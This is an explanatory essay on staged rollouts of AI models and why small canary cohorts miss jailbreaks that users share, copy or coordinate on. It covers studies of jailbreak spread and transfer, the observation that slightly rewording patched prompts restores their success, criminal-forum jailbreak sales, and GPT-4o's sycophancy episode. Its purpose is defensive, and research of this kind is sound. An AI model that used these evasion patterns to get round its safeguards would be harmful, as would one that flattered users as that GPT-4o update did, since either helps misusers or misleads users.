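# Percentage rollouts of AI models when users share jailbreaks and coordinate misuse

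## What does a percentage rollout assume about its users?

In a percentage rollout, the operator of an online service gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users, watches what happens, and raises the share in steps until everyone has it. If trouble appears, the operator returns users to the old version, which is called a rollback. Software companies release ordinary updates this way, and AI companies have adopted the method for models. In November 2025 xAI ran early builds of a new model for its chatbot Grok on a growing share of traffic for two weeks before announcing it, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025).

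Suppose a company with ten million users gives a new model to 1 percent of them. The exposed fraction, written p, is the share of all users who have access at a given moment, so here p = 0.01. The 100,000 people with access are the canary cohort, the first small group to receive the change, and the company watches them for problems. For a week, complaints stay at their usual level and the monitors show nothing alarming, so the company widens access to 10 percent. That would be sensible for an ordinary software update, but with a language model, one of those 100,000 people may have spent the week working out how to get past the safeguards, and may have told two friends, or nobody yet. After the expansion, ten times as many people could use the trick. How much could the company learn about that person from the quiet week, and how much did keeping p at 1 percent limit the damage?

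A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as help someone build a weapon. Companies train models to refuse such requests, and may also add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. In Google's podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, two of the company's safety staff discuss classifiers as one layer of defence among several. Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of request, but a universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests, so its user doesn't have to find a new one each time. The user who finds a working jailbreak is its discoverer, and a user who reuses somebody else's is a copier. Discovery may take weeks, while copying may only require pasting some text.

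### How a canary works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. Engineers install the new version, called the canary, on part of the service, or send a small part of the traffic to it. The rest stays on the old version and serves as the control. Both run at the same time because Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's, and a before-and-after comparison would confuse that difference with the effect of the change. Engineers then compare a few measurements, typically the rate of failed requests and the time each response takes. They widen the rollout if the two versions look alike, and roll back or ask someone to investigate if the canary looks much worse.

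In Google's worked example, a faulty release fails 20 percent of the requests it receives. If the release goes to a 5 percent canary, only 1 percent of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), compared with 20 percent in a full release. The small canary also makes the fault harder to see, because a 1 percent error rate across the whole service may look like noise. Engineers therefore have to measure each version separately to see the 20 percent failure rate.

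Google automates much of this. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, needs at least five minutes of data, and returns only a pass or fail. It tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either is healthy. They believe the system has prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they also report that relative comparisons work very badly for a quantity that is normally zero. That weakness is important here because the number of dangerous answers obtained by jailbreak is, hopefully, normally zero.

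Google wants the canary to be large enough, and to run long enough, to cover the full variety of requests and the busy hours of the day. But a larger canary also exposes more people to the new version if it is broken. New Relic's *Canary deploys best practices*, reporting a talk by Davidovič, describes this trade-off and adds that a slower rollout yields better data but takes longer. Google therefore uses several stages. In the smallest, engineers look only for unmistakable signs such as crashes, and they leave subtler measurements for later stages with more users. Google's *Testing for Reliability* gives a rule of thumb of 0.1 percent of traffic on the first day, then 1, 10 and 100 percent on the days that follow. For the company with ten million users, that is roughly 10,000 people on day one and everybody on day four.

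### Three assumptions

A percentage rollout suits the faults it was designed to catch. Its value depends on three assumptions about users, which are easy to overlook because they hold for ordinary faults.

One assumption is that users' outcomes are independent of one another. For example, if an update crashes the app on one type of phone, a crash on one user's phone doesn't make a crash on another user's phone more likely, so each user in the cohort supplies a separate piece of information. When one person's treatment does change another person's outcome, statisticians call it interference.

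Google's engineers do allow for some interference. They give each fault an "order", U. A fault of order one is code that is simply broken, and its failures grow in proportion to traffic. In a fault of order two, one user's request damages data that a later user's request may read, so failures grow with the square of traffic. If traffic grows exponentially during a rollout, as e^(t/K), where K is the time it takes to multiply by e (about 2.7), then reports of the fault arrive at a rate R proportional to e^(Ut/K). The cumulative number of reports is C = RK/U, so U = RK/C. For a rollout that goes smoothly from 1 to 10 percent in a day, K is about 10.4 hours. Suppose reports are arriving at 100 an hour when the team stops the rollout. A total of about 1,040 reports suggests order one, while about 520 suggests order two, because reports of an order-two fault are more concentrated near the end.

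On Google's account, most bugs are of order one, but chatbots have had higher-order faults. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter bot that picked up material from its conversations. Internet trolls fed it offensive phrases, it began to tweet offensively, and Microsoft removed it. In that case, users affected one another through the bot's own data. A jailbreak can also pass between users outside the service, in a forum post or a private chat, where the company's logs don't record it. The formula for U also requires a person or machine to report each failure. A crash generates a report automatically, but a user whose jailbreak has just worked has no reason to complain.

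The procedure also depends on the cohort resembling the users who come later. Random selection ensures this for people's stable characteristics. If 3 percent of users own the phone that crashes, about 3,000 of the 100,000 in the cohort will own one, and the share will be much the same at each later step. Spotify's *Canary release* describes a similar case, in which crashes are three times as frequent in a canary group of 10,000 users as in the control group, and the operator knows within hours. But a cohort drawn this week only shows how users behave this week. If a jailbreak starts to circulate on the eighth day, the people who join on the ninth can do something that nobody in the cohort knew how to do, even though they are the same sort of people.

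Early use of a system can fail to resemble later use even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a bug in the company's coding tool that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in a corner case, idle sessions, and two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to the company, made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, and to introduce changes that might make the model less capable gradually and after longer waiting periods.

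Finally, the procedure depends on harm being roughly proportional to the fraction of users exposed and stopping at rollback. Google once pushed a caching change to all of YouTube simultaneously, which disabled the service for 13 minutes. Had the change gone to 1 percent of viewers first, only about that share would have lost their videos, and a rollback would have restored them. *Canarying Releases* describes the harm from a bad release as "directly proportional" to the traffic exposed to it, but a footnote limits the analysis to availability and excludes incidents such as data leaks.

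That exception is a large one for AI models, because dangerous instructions extracted with a jailbreak are much more like leaked data than like a stalled video. Engineers can't undo a leak by restoring the old version, and a leak through a 1 percent canary may be as complete as one through the whole service.

Even p is less certain than it looks, because a small share of requests can involve a large share of users, and that share of requests can grow without anyone deciding to raise it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that the company's evaluations and small canary groups failed to catch. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic unintentionally raised the figure, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Over the whole period,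 about 30 percent of active Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

### Limiting harm and producing evidence

A rollout limits how many people are exposed before anyone knows what is wrong with the new version, and it provides data for deciding whether to expand. *SQR* (2018), a paper on enlarging online experiments in steps, separates these purposes: early stages are for containing risk "and not for decision-making". It warns against the common mistake of holding a change at 5 percent for longer because no result is statistically significant yet. A 5 percent stage can catch a disaster, but judging whether the change is an improvement should wait for a later stage with more users, which the paper recommends reaching quickly once the risk looks small.

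Either job can fail while the other succeeds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the evidence failed. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users. The small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and completed the release on 25 April. By that Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people and endorsing their doubts and anger to a degree OpenAI considered a safety concern. The company adjusted the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

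The small test had limited exposure perfectly well. Its weakness was in what it measured, since people tend to like a model that agrees with them. A larger group would probably have liked it too, so the mistake had little to do with sample size. The same caution applies to xAI's two weeks of silent rollout. The result in the company's announcement is that users preferred the new model in 64.78 percent of blind comparisons, which is useful to know and has no bearing on whether anyone had found a way to misuse it. (How much a quiet cohort could prove even with the right measurements is a statistical question of its own.)

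An example based on Google's footnote shows the opposite failure. Suppose a canary version exposes a private database, and the engineers detect the problem and roll back within hours. The canary has revealed the fault, but the data has already leaked. With a jailbreak, a canary can fail both to reveal the problem and to limit the harm. If the person who discovers the jailbreak keeps quiet, the cohort looks safe and the company expands the rollout. If they publish it, the company learns about the problem, but potential copiers learn about it at the same time.

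### What "staged release" has meant for AI

AI developers staged their releases before they adopted canary releases, but at first the stages were larger versions of a model rather than larger shares of users. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It published four sizes over nine months, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them generally meant better text.) Between releases, OpenAI studied risks, worked with four partner institutions and monitored forums where disinformation campaigns organise. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI found discussion of misuse, which had declined by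 mid-May, but no direct misuse of GPT-2 on public forums. They acknowledge that state-backed groups would have been much harder to detect.

In 2019, OpenAI released increasingly powerful versions of its model in stages, but each size went to everyone at once, so p was 1 for that size from the first day. Rollback was impossible because people had downloaded the weights, the files that contain the parameters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still recommends using the time between stages to watch for malicious activity, but it also reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it through its own servers, with plans to publish the weights later.

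When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through its servers. The company wrote that broadening access over time felt "inherently safer" than publishing a model whose access nobody could adjust afterwards. This arrangement lets a company raise and lower p. OpenAI reviewed developers from a waiting list rather than admitting them at random, and the list ended only in November 2021, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported.

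A random percentage is one form of staged release among several. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes others for ordinary software, including invitations that users pass to their friends and a daily cap on sign-ups. Some AI previews in 2026 used vetted access, which means release only to people or organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Public descriptions of a staged release often don't specify its form. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "staging the access to the model" among the possible safety measures in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that phrase could cover any of these forms. When GitHub (2026) added Grok 4.6 to its coding assistant in August, it told customers that the rollout would be gradual and that they should check back soon. The form matters because a waiting list, for example,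 fills up with the people who most wanted access, and only a random draw gives a statistical reason to expect the first users to resemble the rest.

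## How do jailbreaks pass from one user to another?

Users can learn jailbreaks from one another during a rollout. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first large study of how jailbreaks spread among users. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites, and two public datasets. Users of these sources had marked 1,405 of the prompts, about 9 percent, as jailbreaks.

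The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79 percent of which shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The busiest shared 36 across three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A 1 percent canary cohort could easily miss all 28 of these accounts.

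Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families of similar prompts. About 91 percent of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, whereas the 11 larger families averaged seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suspect that people copied and varied the prompts that worked and dropped the others. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how one of the websites helped users choose by letting them vote on each jailbreak and listing the most popular first. But popularity was only a rough guide to what worked, since 16 of the 129 prompts that Shen and colleagues sampled from outside the 11 large families succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

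Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. A rollout that followed Google's four-day rule of thumb would have finished long before a typical jailbreak reached the websites. One family that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because members had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. A jailbreak may therefore have worked in private long before it was posted publicly.

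### What a patch did to copied prompts

Shen and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 before and after OpenAI updated it in November 2023. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 large families with 390 forbidden questions and ran each combination five times, for 107,250 trials. With the jailbreaks, the March 2023 version answered 69 percent of the time on average, and the November version answered 10 percent of the time. The rate for the best prompts fell from nearly 100 percent to 48 percent.

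The update seems to have worked by recognising the jailbreaks themselves. When the researchers attached one of the blocked prompts to a harmless sum, the model refused to add 1 and 1. Changing 1 percent of the words in the best prompts raised their success rate from 48 to 52 percent, changing 5 percent raised it to 78 percent, and changing 10 percent raised it to 86 percent. The researchers usually needed fewer than ten attempts to beat the unaltered prompt. The safeguard was thus much weaker against slightly altered prompts than against exact copies, and altering a prompt takes far less skill than inventing one.

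All six models in the study are obsolete, so its success rates don't apply to 2026 models. The pattern of sharing may still hold, and newer work can be used to partly check this.

### What copiers typed

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million conversations for *WildChat* between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats collected. The chats record what people typed to the models, rather than what they offered to others on forums. Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of ones circulating online.

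The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in all. One of them accounted for 3,903 appearances but had only 211 users, who sent it about 18 times each. A company that counted attempts would see thousands of events there and might imagine thousands of people. The prompt with the most users, 531, was the famous "Do Anything Now", and it had the lowest success rate of the seven, at 16 percent. The others succeeded between 38 and 71 percent of the time. Even if nobody used more than one of the seven, their users made up only 0.6 percent of the roughly 205,000 in the dataset. (Zhao and colleagues counted internet addresses, so the number of people is approximate.)

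### Sharing in 2025 and 2026

Public sharing continued after those early models. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, found 198 distinct jailbreak prompts in online communities between January and May 2025, 43 percent of them on Discord and 31 percent on Reddit. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. About 2 percent of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.6 to 4.1 percent depending on the model. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 69 percent of 2023, because many of the rewritings may have spoiled a prompt that worked as posted. A separate analysis of 22,152 trials in the same paper gives success rates of 11 to 17 percent, so even the approximate success rate is uncertain.

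Open talk of jailbreaking became rarer on the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of posts about classic jailbreaks, in which the model plays a character, fell from 2.0 percent in March 2023 to 0.3 percent. Such prompts may have stopped working, or their users may have moved to other methods or forums.

Criminal forums are one place where jailbreaks could have spread. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew 97,895 threads mentioning AI from an archive of such forums, covering November 2022 to December 2025, and read 3,203 closely. They later added a sample running to July 2026. In the first two years, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime. One soon left the market. People claiming to be its developers wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could do as well with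 a well-known jailbreak.

From late 2024, the forum users were frustrated that working jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to sharing established jailbreaks for open models, which they could run on their own computers and no company could patch. These models were slower and generally much weaker. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, but the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add real friction even when people can get round them.

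If jailbreaks worked for only one week but still took 23 days to move from Reddit or Discord to the websites, most would stop working before they got there. But the two figures come from different years and different communities, and people who know that a jailbreak will soon expire have a reason to pass it on faster, or to sell it.

There is some evidence that people sell jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, quotes a forum user who claimed that channels and bots on the messaging service Telegram sell jailbreak prompts cheaply. In mid-June, ZeroFox found jailbreaks on offer for older Claude models but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released a week earlier. One forum user did claim to have beaten Fable 5's restrictions within a day. An offer to sell a jailbreak is weak evidence that it works, and Hughes and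 colleagues saw a marked rise in scams on the forums in 2026, generally involving fake resale of access to Claude.

### From tutorial to product

In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) follows one person from giving jailbreaks away to building a business on them. Maor heads threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks. On 13 March 2026 (31 March, according to Infosecurity Magazine), somebody using the name Trim joined a Russian-language criminal forum and posted a detailed tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models. He asked for no money, explaining that as a newcomer he wanted to earn the forum's trust by offering something useful. Another member replied at length to confirm that the methods worked. In the tutorial, Trim also told readers where to buy a black-market access key for Claude for $4.

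On 21 June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans a website for security weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. It combines a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 and a second AI model with 14 ordinary scanning tools. He offered the first 50 testers free access and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

Maor considers Trim an early example of a broader trend. That may be right, but Trim is a single case reported by a company that sells security, and the description of its abilities comes from its own advertisement.

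Still, customers of a product like this never need to see the jailbreak, while readers of the tutorial had to follow the instructions and adapt them when Claude refused. If the jailbreak stops working, Trim can replace it for all customers at once. Fifty customers might also reach Claude through a single access key, which Anthropic would see as one busy account. A percentage rollout that draws accounts at random would then admit or exclude all 50 together.

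### Why old jailbreaks can work on new models

Jailbreaks found on one model often work on others, so people who copy them don't always have to start again with each new model. Most of the jailbreaks in the 2023 study were written for ChatGPT, yet the best of them succeeded 91 percent of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and at least 95 percent of the time on two open models from other developers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, has described two jailbreaks that each got past the safeguards of several AI services with almost no change in wording. One of them affected products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

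Before a model answers a prompt, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called representations. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose that if two models represent prompts in similar ways, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one may exploit the same flaw in the other.

To test this, the researchers applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models, and another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They took the average of the ten scores as the jailbreak's strength on that model, and counted the jailbreak as a success if the highest score reached 0.5. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 other prompts that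 each model represented most similarly. They measured the models' similarity by how much these lists overlapped.

A jailbreak that was strong on one model was more likely to succeed on another, and its strength was a better predictor when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. When the researchers trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests, the models' representations became more alike and jailbreaks transferred better between them. This suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

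A company's new model may well resemble its previous one, so old jailbreaks deserve particular attention at a launch. But Angell and colleagues studied open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and they describe transfer to heavily safety-trained models as inconsistent. Gasmi and colleagues found that only 17 percent of their 71 rewritings succeeded more than 2 percent of the time on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A safeguard classifier may also block a prompt that gets past the model.

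Even if each jailbreak is unlikely to transfer to a new model, at least one may work if many are in circulation. Suppose there are 500 when a company launches a model, and each has a 1 percent chance of working on it. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one works would be 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. But prompts in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. If the 500 belonged to 50 families, and each family worked or failed as a block, the probability would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. A count of circulating prompts can therefore exaggerate the danger, though in this invented example the danger is still substantial after the correction.

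Users can therefore start copying jailbreaks before the rollout begins, since nobody in the canary cohort has to discover one. This partly helps the company when the jailbreaks are public, because it can collect them and try them on the new model before launch. If it misses one that works, some members of the cohort will probably try it in the first few days. A jailbreak that a private group has been saving is harder to catch, both before launch and early in the rollout.

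### Copying, coordination and news

Jailbreak attempts by different users can be related because one user copied another, the users are working together, or they all read the same news. The distinction matters when comparing a canary with its control group.

Copying jailbreaks is a form of interference, and it can cross from one group to the other. Suppose a user in the canary group posts a jailbreak they found, and users in the control group discover that it works on the old model too. Successful jailbreaks then rise in both groups. An automated test that checks only whether the canary is worse than the control may pass the new model, even though its release led to the jailbreak's discovery.

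Coordination means that people agree on what to do or when to do it. The Discord members who asked one another to keep their jailbreaks private were coordinating on secrecy, though this is much less than a joint attack. A more patient group could agree to leave a new model alone until the company had released it to everyone. The company would then see little misuse from the group during the canary period, and a larger cohort or a longer wait would help only if the group lost patience before the full release.

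News can prompt a burst of similar attempts by people who have no contact with each other. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot will give forbidden answers when asked in a certain way, thousands of readers may try it that evening. Because these attempts share a cause, a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones. The canary's control group helps account for this effect, because users of the old model read the same news. It helps less when the story is about the new model and only the canary cohort can try it.

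It can be hard to tell from a company's records where users got a jailbreak. The 531 people who used "Do Anything Now" in the WildChat data might have got it from friends, a Discord server or an article, and the text they typed would be the same.

### How many copiers do harm?

Public data can't show how jailbreaks pass from one user to another, partly because they can't show how many people copy them. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and the jailbreaks they collected there came from 183 accounts. It is unknown whether, or how often, the other members used the prompts.

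People also jailbreak for different reasons. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 13.4 percent of participants said they had done it for entertainment, 14.2 percent to explore what the system could do, and 13.2 percent to get specific information, which could be medical advice or instructions for a crime.

Datasets of real conversations show more of what people ask for, but researchers usually measure success with automated scores for offensive content. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) counts a jailbreak as successful when both the user's message and the model's answer score as toxic. That standard could count a rude joke and miss a politely worded exchange about making a poison. In WildChat, 88.5 percent of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation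 tool flagged were sexual. Much of that may be harmless fiction, but some sexual uses do serious harm. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a discussion thread on 4chan devoted to making sexual images of people without their consent, where users discuss jailbroken general-purpose models.

Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded at cybercrime with jailbroken or purpose-built criminal chatbots. However, they studied forums that anyone can join, and criminals have good reason not to announce a profitable method there. Measuring the harm would require tracing a jailbreak from the post to the user who copied it, then to the chatbot's answer, and then to what the user did with that answer. The AI company may be able to see the answer, but the user usually acts on it somewhere else.

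## How much does a quiet small cohort prove?

If a company finds no misuse in its canary cohort, it has some evidence that misuse is rare. When users act independently of one another, the company can measure the strength of that evidence with the rule of three, a formula doctors use for complications they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if none of n patients has suffered a complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n.

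### The rule of three

Let q be the probability that any one user gets dangerous help from the model during the canary week. If users are independent, the probability of a quiet week, in which none of n users gets such help, is (1 − q)^n. This equals 5 percent when n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), or about −2.996. Since ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the solution is q ≈ 3/n. Any higher q would make a quiet week even less likely, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on q with 95 percent confidence.

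For a company with ten million users and a 1 percent cohort, n is 100,000 and the limit is 0.003 percent. At full release, that would mean at most about 300 misusers.

The limit of 300 can also be derived from the chance that the cohort contains no misusers. If 300 of the ten million users would misuse the model, each has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the cohort, so the chance that all 300 are left out is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The limit on misusers at full release is therefore 3/p, where p is the fraction of users in the cohort. A 0.1 percent cohort gives a limit of 3,000, and a 10 percent cohort gives 30. The limit doesn't depend on the total number of users, so a 1 percent cohort at a company with a billion users also gives 300.

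The true number could be zero, so the limit isn't an estimate of it. Drug regulators also use the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect that never appeared in a trial look more common than it is.

The calculation also assumes that the company notices every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long, before trusting a count of zero. If a company's monitors catch only one incident in ten, a quiet week puts an upper limit of 3/n on the rate of detected incidents and 30/n on the rate of all incidents. The limit for the 1 percent cohort then rises from 300 misusers to 3,000.

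Suppose the monitors are perfect, the week is quiet, and the company releases the model to everyone. A few days later, one user discovers a jailbreak and posts it, and 20,000 people copy it, which is 67 times the limit.

The limit stopped holding because users influenced one another, not because the company happened to pick an unrepresentative cohort. If 20,000 people had already been misusing the model during the canary week, about 200 of them would have been in the cohort, and the chance of missing them all would have been 0.998^100,000, which is effectively zero. The limit was correct for that week, when nobody was misusing the model. But the rule assumes independence, meaning that q is a fixed property of each user that other users can't change, and one person's post raised the average q from under 0.003 percent to 0.2 percent. The assumption is much safer in surgery, because one patient's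 complication usually doesn't make the next patient's more likely.

### Why the cohort usually misses the discoverer

Since one discovery can lead to thousands of incidents, the company needs to know how likely the cohort is to contain the discoverer. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the ten million users could find a jailbreak, and that each of them, given access to the model, has a 20 percent chance of finding one within a week. Unless these people can get into the cohort on purpose, each has a 1 percent chance of being in it. The probability that any particular one of them is in the cohort and finds a jailbreak that week is therefore 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.002. The probability that none of the 50 does is 0.998^50, or about 90 percent.

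At full release, all 50 have access, and the probability that none succeeds in a week is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. So the company will probably see a quiet week in the cohort, but someone will almost certainly jailbreak the model within a week of full release.

The company learns almost nothing from the quiet week about whether the model can be broken, which is what it most wanted to know. Suppose it initially sees a 50 percent chance that the model is as easy to break as in this example, and a 50 percent chance that nobody can break it. A quiet week has a probability of 90 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is breakable falls from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47 percent.

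Waiting longer with the same cohort doesn't help much. Over four weeks, a capable person with access has a 59 percent chance of succeeding, but the chance of a quiet month is still 74 percent. Even if the company waited forever, there would be a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) that none of the 50 capable people was in the cohort. A larger cohort helps more. With 10 percent of users, the chance of a quiet week falls to 36 percent, and to get it down to 5 percent the company would have to admit about 29 percent of its users, or 2.9 million people.

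The result depends very little on whether there are a few highly skilled people or many less skilled ones. If 5,000 people each had a 0.2 percent chance of success, the cohort would still have a 90 percent chance of a quiet week. The result depends mainly on D, the number of people who would find a jailbreak independently in the first week of a full release, which averages ten in both cases. The chance that the cohort produces no discovery is about e^(−pD), where p is the fraction of users in the cohort. For this chance to be 5 percent, pD has to be 3, so with a 1 percent cohort D has to be 300. A cohort of that size therefore reliably catches only easy jailbreaks, which at least about 300 people would have found on their own.

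These calculations are generous to the company because they assume it notices every discovery inside the cohort. If it notices only half, the chance that it sees none in the first week rises from 90 to 95 percent.

### Cohorts made of groups

So far, the company has picked each member of the cohort separately. It might instead give the new model to whole organisations or regions, perhaps because an employer wants all its staff on the same version. Colleagues share training, tools and group chats, so their outcomes are likely to be more alike than those of strangers. Researchers who study farms, households or villages have the same problem. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that outcomes vary both between groups and within them, so 100 members of the same group provide less information than 100 individuals chosen at random from the whole population.

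The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the outcomes of people in the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if everyone in a group has the same outcome. For groups of m people, the effective sample size, which is the number of independent people who would provide as much information, is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is called the design effect. Suppose the 100,000 people in the cohort come from 1,000 organisations with 100 people each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the cohort has about 16,800 effective users. Using that number in the rule of three is only a rough adjustment, but it raises the limit at full release from 300 misusers to about 1,800.

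Adding more people from the same organisations hardly helps. With 200 people from each, the cohort doubles to 200,000 but the effective number rises only to about 18,300, and it can never exceed 1,000/0.05, or 20,000. Doubling the number of organisations would double the effective number. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise advises people planning trials in classrooms and hospitals that the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

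An intraclass correlation of 0.05 is realistic for ordinary outcomes such as test results, where most values are between 0 and 0.20 according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Rare outcomes tend to have much lower correlations. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites five community trials in which the correlation for maternal deaths was between 0 and 0.00051, but adds that estimates for such rare events are unreliable. However, even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. If the cohort consisted of ten regions with 10,000 users each, a ρ of 0.0005 would give a design effect of 6, about the same as in the example with organisations.

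A company can avoid most of this loss by picking individuals at random, but that hides how correlated users will be at full release. Imagine that all ten million users belong to communities of 100 people who tell one another about jailbreaks. In a random 1 percent cohort, each member has on average about one fellow community member (99 × 0.01 = 0.99). If ρ is still 0.05, the design effect is about 1.05, and the 100,000 users are worth about 95,000 independent ones. At full release, the communities are the same, but everyone has 99 fellow members with access, and the design effect rises to 5.95.

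In reality, ρ would probably rise too, since copying grows as access widens. Nobody can estimate ρ from the quiet cohort, because it had no incidents whose clustering could be measured. A cohort of whole communities would have fewer effective users but could reveal copying, though only if somebody in one of them found a jailbreak worth copying.

### Forecasting from failed attempts

A quiet cohort provides so little information partly because each attempt counts only as a success or a failure, so a jailbreak that almost worked looks the same as one that was hopeless. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extract more information from the failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a query 999 times and answer it the next time. Jones and colleagues use a small test to estimate each query's probability of producing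 the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest values to forecast how high the probabilities will go among many more queries.

As a simplified example, suppose that the most dangerous of 100 test queries succeeds once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will succeed once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten. A company that tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though their elicitation probabilities would show the risk rising as the number of queries grows.

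The actual method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, ψ = −log(−log P), which rises as P rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, gives reasons to expect that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a, and they convert this back into a probability. They use it as the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

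To test the forecasts, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They calculated the probability that the models under test would give a particular harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across four models and all the sizes they tried, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than just the highest ones.

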